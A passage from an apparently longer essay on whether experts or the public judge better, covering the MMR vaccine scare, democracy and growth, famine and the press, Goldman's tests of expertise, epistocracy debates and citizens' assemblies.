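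Independent central banks can also be wrong together. In 2021 many of them expected inflation to be temporary, but they used similar models, so their judgements were not independent of one another. Lawrence Summers, who co-wrote the 1993 study, warned in February 2021 that inflation might not be temporary. The US Federal Reserve kept interest rates near zero until March 2022, by which time inflation was almost 8%. In Britain, inflation reached 11.1% that October.

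Central bankers did change course, because inflation figures come out every month and nobody can hide them for long. The Bank of England's governor also has to write a public letter to the government whenever inflation is more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, which elected ministers set. In Turkey, President Erdoğan insisted that high interest rates cause inflation and dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. One country proves little, but Turkey's experience suggests that overruling experts can do economic damage too.

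### When much of the public was wrong

In February 1998 a British doctor, Andrew Wakefield, and twelve colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children with bowel and developmental problems. Some of the parents thought the problems had begun after the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. The paper did not claim to have proved a link with autism, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have separate vaccines instead. Health officials and almost all specialists replied that the combined vaccine was safe.

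Many people were not convinced that the MMR vaccine was safe. *Towards a Better Map* (Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, 2003) found that 53% of the British public thought the evidence for and against it was about equal, apparently because the media gave both sides similar coverage. Only 23% knew that most of the evidence supported the vaccine. The share of two-year-olds in England who were vaccinated fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04.

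A fall of twelve points matters a great deal for measles. If nobody were immune, each case might infect about 15 others. If a share v of people are immune and everyone mixes evenly, each case infects about 15 × (1 − v). If 95% are immune, that is 0.75, and outbreaks die out. At 92% it is 1.2, and at 80% it is 3, so outbreaks can grow quickly. Older people's immunity delayed the effect, but confirmed cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008.

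The experts were right about the MMR vaccine. A 2002 Danish study of 537,303 children found that those who had received it were no more likely to develop autism, and later studies found the same. The journalist Brian Deer discovered that lawyers preparing a case against the manufacturers had been paying Andrew Wakefield. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010, and the medical regulator struck him off the medical register. By 2013–14 about 93% of two-year-olds were getting the vaccine, though the figure has since fallen below 90%.

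*Anatomy of a Health Scare* (Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth, 2011) found that uptake of the MMR vaccine fell faster in areas with more educated people, who may have heard about the controversy sooner. People also had a reason to doubt the government, because ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Wakefield was a qualified doctor writing in a leading journal, so it was difficult for the public to decide whether to believe him or his profession.

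Averaging opinions would not have helped much here, since parents' errors came from the same headlines. A newspaper reporter eventually exposed what was behind the scare, but the free press had already spread it for years.

### Why a list of disasters can't give a failure rate

We can't tell from cases like these whether authorities who claim to know better are usually wrong, because people remember disasters and write books about them, while hardly anybody writes about a government laboratory that set a sensible limit for lead in drinking water. Working out a failure rate would require counting every time authorities overruled other people, including the times it went well.

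A list of disasters can't show which kind of government fails more often unless we also know how many schemes each kind launched. Suppose historians know of 30 disastrous schemes by governments that nobody could overrule and ten by governments that answered to voters. If both kinds launched the same number of schemes, the first kind failed three times as often. But if the first launched 3,000 and the second only 200, their failure rates were 1% and 5%.

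The list also makes dissenters look wiser than they are. Vavilov and the aerosol scientists were right, which is why their stories are famous. Wakefield was also a dissenter, but he was wrong, and health agencies receive many other warnings that turn out to be baseless. An agency that acted on all of them would make different mistakes, so a warning to WHO does not by itself show that it ignored good evidence. The better argument against WHO is that the warning came from specialists in how particles move through air, a subject on which its committee had little expertise.

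### Democracies, autocracies and growth

Comparing whole countries avoids some of this selection, because researchers can include countries where nothing memorable happened. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They estimate that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer per person 25 years later than it would otherwise have been, which amounts to growing about 0.7 percentage points faster each year.

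The main difficulty in measuring democracy's effect on growth is that dictatorships often fall during a slump, and economies tend to recover from slumps under any government. Acemoglu and colleagues deal with this by comparing countries with similar recent growth. Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016), in *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, asked 165 specialists why particular countries had become democratic. They then looked only at transitions that had little to do with the economy, and found that growth did not rise afterwards.

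Some autocracies also exaggerate their growth. Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night, measured by satellite. He estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so one that reports 5.4% may have grown by only 4%. Studies that rely on official figures may therefore underestimate how much democracy helps growth. On balance, the evidence leans towards a modest benefit, but the question is far from settled.

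Researchers agree more widely that economic results vary more under autocracy. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance*, found that growth differs more among less democratic countries and swings more from year to year within them. Singapore became rich under one party that never lost power, while Zaire's income collapsed under Mobutu. Two autocracies growing at 7% and −1% a year would have the same average growth rate as two democracies both growing at 3%. But after 30 years, the first autocracy would be 7.6 times as rich as when it started, the second would be a quarter poorer, and each democracy would be 2.4 times as rich.

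Part of the reason may be that more depends on one person in an autocracy. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but the study found no such effect in democracies. A country that gives one person great power may do very well if that person is good at the job, but its citizens can do little if he isn't.

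### Autocrats are not experts

These comparisons are weaker evidence about rule by experts than they seem, because autocrats seldom get power by answering questions correctly. They win wars, inherit thrones or outmanoeuvre their colleagues. Mao, for example, was a talented revolutionary, but that did not qualify him to decide how closely farmers should plant rice.

Autocrats may even have a reason to avoid good advisers. Egorov and Sonin (2011) argue in *Dictators and Their Viziers* that a capable adviser is also better at judging when a plot would succeed, so a nervous ruler may prefer someone loyal but less capable. Stalin's treatment of the geneticists fits this pattern, but his decision to keep his physicists does not.

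Democracies also routinely rely on experts in independent central banks, drug regulators and courts, but elected politicians can usually change the rules these bodies work under. Autocracies tend to lack elections, free newspapers and independent courts all at once. If they perform worse, any of those gaps could be the cause, and a government of experts might not have all of them. The evidence on regimes is therefore a good reason to worry about unaccountable power, but it bears only indirectly on expertise.

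### Famine and a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Governments can usually prevent famine quite cheaply, by moving food or by paying people to work on public projects so that they can buy it. Newspapers report early on where people are going hungry, and elections give governments a strong reason to act.

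India is Sen's main example. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule. The authorities said little about it until *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs and angry editorials. Relief then increased. India has had serious droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine comparable to Bengal's. China had no such newspapers during its famine in 1959. Sen quotes Mao telling party officials in 1962 that without democracy the leadership would not know what was happening below.

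Whether Sen's rule holds depends on what counts as a substantial famine. Rubin (2009), in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection*, argues that Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 fit the rule poorly, though far fewer people died there than in the great famines. The effect of the press is also hard to separate from that of markets. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in economies without markets, such as those of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea. None of these countries had a free press either.

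Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, avoid this problem by comparing states within India, which all had markets and elections. When harvests failed, states where more people read newspapers distributed more food and spent more on relief. This is good evidence for Sen's mechanism, although those states may also have differed in other ways, such as wealth or literacy.

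A free press is much less effective against ordinary hunger than against famine, because newspapers report a sudden famine but usually not a clinic that has never had medicine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that if India's death rate in the 1980s had been 7 per thousand people, like China's, instead of 12, about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. Over eight years that is more than 30 million people, as many as the middle estimate for the Chinese famine. China's government, which had failed so badly in 1959, was much better at providing basic health care.

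### Knowing more and being corrected

These cases don't support a general rule of trusting either experts or the public. Geneticists knew better than Lysenko, and Chinese farmers knew better than their officials. Physicists knew better than infectious disease doctors, but those same doctors knew better than many parents about the MMR vaccine.

They fit better with the idea that it matters how quickly an authority can find out that it is wrong. But the length of the delay explains only some of the differences:

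| Case | Early warning | Change of course | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lysenko's biology | Specialists ask for tests, 1929 | Genetics returns after 1964 | 35 years |
| Great Leap Forward | Peng's letter, July 1959 | Systematic response, summer 1960 | About a year |
| Groundnuts | Clearing falls far behind, 1947 | Scheme abandoned, 1950 | About three years |
| Airborne COVID-19 | Experts' petition, April 2020 | WHO calls aerosols important, April 2021 | About a year |
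| Smallpox in West and Central Africa | First field results, around the start of the campaign | New strategy, a year and a half into the campaign | Under two years |

China's government responded at least as quickly as WHO did, and sooner than the British in Tanganyika. Millions died because people cannot survive a year without food, and because the government imposed the same quotas on the whole country and did not let people make other arrangements. When a mistake can kill quickly, it is safer to try a policy in one region first, and even a wise authority that welcomed criticism would have needed to do that in 1958.

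Knowledge still matters, because somebody has to recognise the error and suggest something better. Henderson could change his strategy only because Foege had tested another one. If nobody had known how to find and contain outbreaks, WHO could have learned from honest reports from Java that it was failing, but not what to do about it.

Freedom to complain isn't always enough either. WHO's critics could publish letters, speak to newspapers and petition its leaders without being arrested, but the committee could go on thinking the critics were wrong. Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a more successful challenge by nurses in Quebec. In April 2020 their union asked for high-grade masks in care homes, where most of the province's cases were. In June the director of public health forbade health workers to use them except during a few procedures. The union went to a labour tribunal, which heard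 experts from both sides and ruled in the nurses' favour in March 2021. The judge knew less about viruses than the public health institute, but he could require its experts to answer questions. More than a hundred health professionals then signed a letter saying he had got the science wrong.

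## Can a society identify its best judges and give them power?

The judge in Quebec had to choose between two groups of experts who all knew more about viruses than he did. Jurors, ministers and voters often face the same problem, and so would any society that wanted to give its best judges more power. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that laypeople can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments that each expert gives;
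- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- what other experts think of their ability, including their formal qualifications;
- their interests and biases;
- their record of being right.

### Testing the evidence

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's premises or tell how strongly those premises support her conclusion. When two experts disagree, laypeople can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some sign of greater expertise. It is a weak sign, because a well-coached expert can answer quickly and confidently and still be wrong.

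Counting experts works only if they don't simply follow one another. Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, her acceptance makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. When a second expert agrees with her, Goldman shows that the odds should be multiplied by

P(he agrees, if she accepts it and it is true) / P(he agrees, if she accepts it and it is false)

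Suppose the odds that an expert's claim is true are 4 to 1, and a second expert agrees with her. His agreement multiplies those odds by a ratio: his chance of agreeing if the claim is true, divided by his chance of agreeing if it is false. If he is as good as she is and judges independently, the ratio is 4 and the odds rise to 16 to 1. If he always copies her, the ratio is 1 and his agreement adds nothing, nor would the agreement of a hundred more copiers. If he checks her reasoning and agrees with 90% of her true claims and 60% of her false ones, the ratio is 1.5 and the odds rise to 6 to 1. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

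Qualifications help to separate doctors from quacks, but they are less useful for ranking doctors, and academic standing had little connection with accuracy in the forecasting studies. An expert's interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, and it makes both headcounts and qualifications misleading.

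Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but everybody there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the car starts after a repair. People with proven records can then vouch for others, including their own students. But a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right, and few people who advise on schools or foreign policy have ever had their forecasts scored.

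*No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* objects that it takes expertise to use such criteria as Goldman intends. Someone who counts unanswered objections, for example, may not know which ones deserved an answer.

### Can ordinary people judge scientists?

Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can work out whom to believe about a scientific question. They should check whether a person has published research in the field, has been honest, and responds to criticism, and then whether the trustworthy experts agree. If they don't yet, she advises laypeople to suspend judgement.

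People who don't know a subject can sometimes still check whether someone responds to criticism. In one of Anderson's examples, a man says that no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats that there are no such fossils. An onlooker who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

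Anderson tried her method on climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. She quickly found a survey in which 97% of climatologists publishing on the subject said human activity was a significant cause of warming. She also found a petition with more than 31,000 signatures against this view. *Scientific American* had checked 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science, and found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign.

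Anderson's method would also have served British parents well during the MMR scare, when almost all specialists agreed that the vaccine was safe. It would have misled someone asking in April 2020 whether COVID-19 was airborne, because WHO and most infectious disease doctors were wrong. Laypeople who use it will usually be right, but they will share the experts' mistakes.

Many people don't carry out these checks. Anderson reports that the share of Americans who believed most scientists thought warming was happening fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010, while the scientists were becoming more certain. She partly blames newspapers that gave both sides similar space and people's habit of talking mainly to those who agree with them.

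People also tend to judge whether someone is an expert by what that person concludes. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues that Anderson describes, people read about authors with strong academic credentials. When an author said that climate change was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communal values called him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he said that the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second called him one.

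Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) found in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise* that people judge experts quite sensibly when they don't know the experts' opinions. Relevant training, long research and recognition from other scientists raised trust much more than an Ivy League degree or a large following on social media. The researchers then asked 1,776 people about the author of a book on abortion. Sharing the author's view affected trust more than twice as much as the author's qualifications did. People trusted a mechanical engineer with little research experience who agreed with them more than an experienced medical researcher who didn't. Both sides of the debate were equally prone to this.

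Abortion is a hard test because the dispute is largely moral, and someone who thinks a researcher is badly wrong about morality has some reason to doubt her judgement. People may be more open to experts they distrust on other topics. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise*, a study of more than 7,500 people in five countries, found that populists were less willing to accept expert advice, but that stronger arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded everyone else.

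### When only experts can recognise experts

People can trust aeronautical engineers because planes rarely crash. They can't judge particle physics this way, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that nuclear power stations produce electricity. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen uses the term "cognitive islands" for fields that have neither a test outsiders can understand nor a link to another field that has one. He thinks morality and art are likely examples. Macroeconomics may be close to one.

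People who know something about such a field can still find better judges than themselves. If a colleague keeps raising arguments that a person missed but later accepts, the colleague is probably the better thinker. But someone whose moral sense is seriously wrong will tend to choose advisers with the same faults, and their advice will make that person's moral sense worse. Nguyen stresses that this can happen to people who are sincerely trying to learn.

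These fields also have no test of expertise that everybody accepts. Nguyen points out that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but still trust different economists. A government that promised to follow the best economists would first have to side with one of these groups.

### The case for unequal power

The philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted almost everyone to have a vote, but not an equal one. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, perhaps three for a foreman, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, he added that even the poorest person should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that educated people should never have enough extra votes to outvote everybody else.

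Mill thought only a fool would be offended that a wiser person's opinion counted for more, and he suggested giving a lawyer at least five votes to an unskilled labourer's one. By Shapley and Grofman's formula for weighting votes by accuracy, five to one would be right if the lawyer voted correctly about 73% of the time and the labourer 55%. Nobody can measure how often each votes correctly, and Mill used occupation as a rough guide. Belgium gave some citizens two or three votes from 1893 to 1919, partly on the basis of education, and British graduates could vote for separate university MPs until 1950.

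Jason Brennan, the best-known living defender of epistocracy, argues that people have a right to competent decisions from voters, as they do from juries. If a jury convicts a man without looking at the evidence, the state should not imprison him. Brennan applies the same principle to elections because they also help to decide who pays taxes, goes to prison or fights in a war. He admits that an exam for voters would be somewhat unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about who should pass, but he thinks letting incompetent voters rule is worse. Landa and Pevnick's *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* quotes him calling restricted suffrage "about as unjust as voting age laws".

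Brennan has suggested several ways to give knowledge more weight. One is a council that could veto laws but not make them. Vandamme (2019), in *What’s Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, explains that anyone could join by passing a hard exam, and that all citizens could vote on what the exam should cover. In *Debating Democracy* (2022), written with Landemore, Brennan favours a system in which everybody can vote, and voters also take a short quiz on basic political facts and give details such as their income and sex. Statisticians would use these answers to estimate what the same public would choose if it were well informed, much as Althaus did, and that estimate would decide the result.

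### Knowing better and being in charge

David Estlund answers people who claim power because they know more with the question "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour may know what a man should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that a ranking of citizens by wisdom would not meet this standard.

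Brennan agrees that knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to rule. But he argues that people can lose that right through ignorance, and that uninformed voters are also trying to rule others. This answers Estlund's question well, but it supports epistocracy only if the people who keep their power would make better decisions.

Estlund doubts that giving power to people who do well in an exam would lead to better decisions. They may have other things in common, such as class or race, that bias their decisions in ways nobody can fully identify. For example, if a town has 500 drivers and 500 bus users, and only the 300 drivers and 100 bus users who pass the exam can vote, drivers will have three-quarters of the votes on transport.

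The town could correct bus users' share of the vote by counting each of their votes three times. *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (Sean Ingham and David Wiens, 2021) extends the objection beyond familiar categories such as race and class, so that it also applies to corrections like this one. Suppose that 80 of the 100 bus users who passed are students who want lower fares, while 320 of the 400 who failed work night shifts and want late buses. If the other 20 who passed want late buses and the other 80 who failed want lower fares, 68% of all bus users want late buses, but only 20% of those who passed do. The correction would give bus users the right share of the vote but still misrepresent what most of them want. A statistical estimate of informed opinion would have the same problem unless somebody had asked about night work.

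Brennan answers that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, so informed voters would not ignore everyone else's interests. He also points out that uninformed people often support policies that harm them. But public-spirited voters may still not know what other people need. For example, a voter who drives may not know that the two o'clock bus is the only way home for the hospital's cleaners.

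María Pía Méndez makes a related objection, that a well-informed elite would not know how other people want policies carried out. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, replies that people who know little about politics may not know how to make a policy work either, and that better decisions elsewhere could outweigh the loss. He adds that an easy exam would exclude fewer people. However, an easier exam would also do less to improve the electorate, which is the reason for having one.

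### Who writes the exam?

People also disagree about what a good voter needs to know. Brennan thinks citizens could settle this by a vote, because it is easier to say what experts should know than to identify the best ones. Many people who couldn't choose a good surgeon would agree that surgeons should know anatomy. Politics has fewer undisputed subjects, though, and an exam question about the effects of a minimum wage would favour one side's economists. Limiting the exam to undisputed facts, as Brennan suggests, avoids this problem but leaves out much of what voters need to know.

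Gibbons mentions a further difficulty raised by Brian Kogelmann. Competent voters need information, but they also need sound moral judgement and the will to act on it, which are much harder to test. A clever voter who wants to rob a minority would still pass a test of knowledge.

The people who run an exam can also misuse it. For decades, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting, often by giving them harder questions or marking them more strictly. Congress suspended the tests in 1965 and let the federal government register voters. By 1967, registration among black adults in Mississippi had risen from about 7% to 60%.

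Defenders of epistocracy can reply that politicians also abuse democratic rules, for example by redrawing district boundaries to suit themselves. But a politician who does this usually leaves his opponents with votes they can use against him, while a rigged exam takes those votes away. Gibbons, who is sympathetic to epistocracy, calls preventing such abuse "a tremendously difficult problem".

### Do experts err as badly as voters?

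Other critics of Brennan doubt that anyone knows enough to deserve extra power. In *Power Without Knowledge* (2019), Jeffrey Friedman argues that social scientists can't reliably predict how people will respond to a policy, because people act on their own ideas, which differ and change. A doctorate may make an economist more confident in her theory even if the theory is wrong.

The evidence only partly supports this. Tetlock's experts easily beat the students, even outside their own subjects, and the economists' errors in predicting the German schools experiment were about half as large as the public's. Epistocracy only requires people who judge better than the voters they would replace, and the forecasting results suggest that these would be well-informed people in general rather than specialists.

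A quiz may not identify the best judges, however, because general political knowledge was a poor guide to the effect of specific facts in Gilens's study. If the problem is that voters lack facts, a government can try to supply them before taking away anyone's vote.

### Elections as a way of choosing experts

Landa and Pevnick think critics of epistocracy have overlooked how much representative democracy resembles it, since elected officials make the laws that everyone else must obey. Landa and Pevnick argue that in a well-designed system, these officials would make better decisions than citizens voting directly on each policy.

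Officials have more reason than citizens to study a bill, partly because each official's vote matters more. If everybody voted by tossing a coin, one member of a 601-seat parliament would cast the deciding vote about 3% of the time, while one of 30 million voters would do so about once in 7,000 elections. Real elections are rarely that close, so a citizen's chance is usually even smaller. Officials can also lose their jobs if things go badly. Landa and Pevnick think voters need less knowledge to judge officials by results than to judge bills, because they can notice that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it.

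These incentives would improve almost any capable person, so citizens don't have to agree beforehand on who is wisest. Voters can replace officials who turn out to be biased, which they couldn't do with a permanent class of people who had passed an exam. Landa and Pevnick also think repeated elections can gradually select better people, but they admit that many democracies fail to do this.

Voters can judge results only when they can see them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Politicians who want to keep their jobs may therefore learn to spend on relief rather than preparation.

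Calling this system epistocracy is also a stretch. If almost anybody would decide well in office, the argument supports giving decisions to a small accountable group, whether or not its members know more to begin with.

### Choosing by lot

A government can also choose a small group by lot instead of by election or exam. Landemore prefers assemblies chosen this way because elections favour people who are rich, confident and well connected. Her argument for including different kinds of people draws on Hong and Page's model, but she can also cite real assemblies.

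The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of people answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998. The share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and Texas later built more wind power than any other state. At America in One Room, a poll of 523 registered voters in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%.

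Citizens' assemblies usually meet for longer and write recommendations:

| Assembly | What it recommended | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 2006–07 | A new voting system, by 94 votes to 8 | 63% of voters rejected it |
| Ireland, 2016–18 | Legal abortion without restriction as to reasons, by 64% | 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban |
| France, 2019–20 | 149 measures on climate change | The government weakened or dropped many of them |
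| France, 2022–23 | Some form of assisted dying, by about 76% | The National Assembly passed a bill at first reading in May 2025 |

Some cities are going further. In 2024 the Council of Paris adopted measures on homelessness that the city's permanent citizens' assembly had drafted.

Landa and Pevnick object that an assembly that considers only one subject can't weigh it against others. It may find the best way to run hospitals without knowing what the money could do for schools, and several assemblies might each decide against the same group. An assembly that handled every subject could avoid this, but its members would have to learn as much as members of parliament. Members chosen by lot also don't stand for election, which frees them from campaign donors but means voters can't remove them.

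Random selection doesn't fully remove hidden bias either, because people can refuse to take part. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and received 1,748 replies, from which they chose about 110 members who together matched the country in age, education, region and concern about climate change. People who give up several weekends to discuss policy may still differ from those who don't, just as the students in the bus example differed from the night workers.

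### Does learning lead to better decisions?

People who take part in deliberative polls usually know more facts by the end. In one such poll, America in One Room, participants also changed their minds more than a similar group who stayed at home, so the event itself probably caused the changes. But neither result shows that the new opinions were better. The knowledge tests mostly cover what the organisers chose to teach, and there is no objective test of whether an immigration policy is good.

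A referendum also can't show that an assembly was right. Irish voters agreed with their assembly and Ontario's voters didn't, but the majority might have been mistaken in either case. A better test would be to have an assembly forecast things that people can later check, such as what a wind farm will cost, and compare its forecasts with those of experts and of citizens who had only read the briefing papers. Organisers could also run several assemblies on the same question with different speakers. If they all reached the same answer, that answer would be less likely to depend on who had spoken.

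The choice of speakers matters because assembly members, like other laypeople, have to decide which experts to believe. They are better placed than most to do this because they have several weekends, can question both sides in person, and can ask the experts who pays them. Anderson showed that people could make such checks at home, and an assembly gives them a reason to do so.

### Ends for the public, means for experts

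Many people on both sides would let the public choose the goals and experts advise on how to reach them, as long as the public can dismiss those in charge. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended a version of this division of labour. Citizens need to know less under it, because they can decide to help the poorest without knowing which tax would do it best.

The arrangement works fairly well for inflation, where British ministers set a target, the Bank of England tries to meet it, and everyone can see the result. With most aims, it is harder to check how well they have been pursued. Landa and Pevnick imagine citizens who tell their representatives to reduce the racial wealth gap as much as possible. The gap narrows substantially, and the representatives say nobody could have done better. To check this claim, citizens would need the expertise that the arrangement was supposed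 to make unnecessary for them.

People may also disagree about which things are means and which are ends. In another of Landa and Pevnick's examples, citizens ask their government to minimise the loss of innocent life, and it bans both private handguns and abortion. Many citizens would object that they never agreed to trade away those rights. To prevent this, they would have to rank all their aims in advance, which would be harder than choosing between particular laws.

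Experts also make value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose that asking everyone to wear masks causes one unit of harm through inconvenience, and prevents ten units of harm if a virus is airborne but none otherwise. The request is worth making once there is more than a 10% chance that the virus is airborne. A scientist who waits until she is 95% sure is accepting a large risk on other people's behalf, even if she thinks she is only being careful about the facts. She could instead report the probability and let ministers decide whether to act on it.

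The power to dismiss people is least useful when mistakes take a long time to appear. An error in a pension scheme may not show for thirty years, when its designers will have retired. Governments can judge advisers sooner by making them publish forecasts of early results, such as how many workers will join in the first year, and paying somebody else to score the forecasts.
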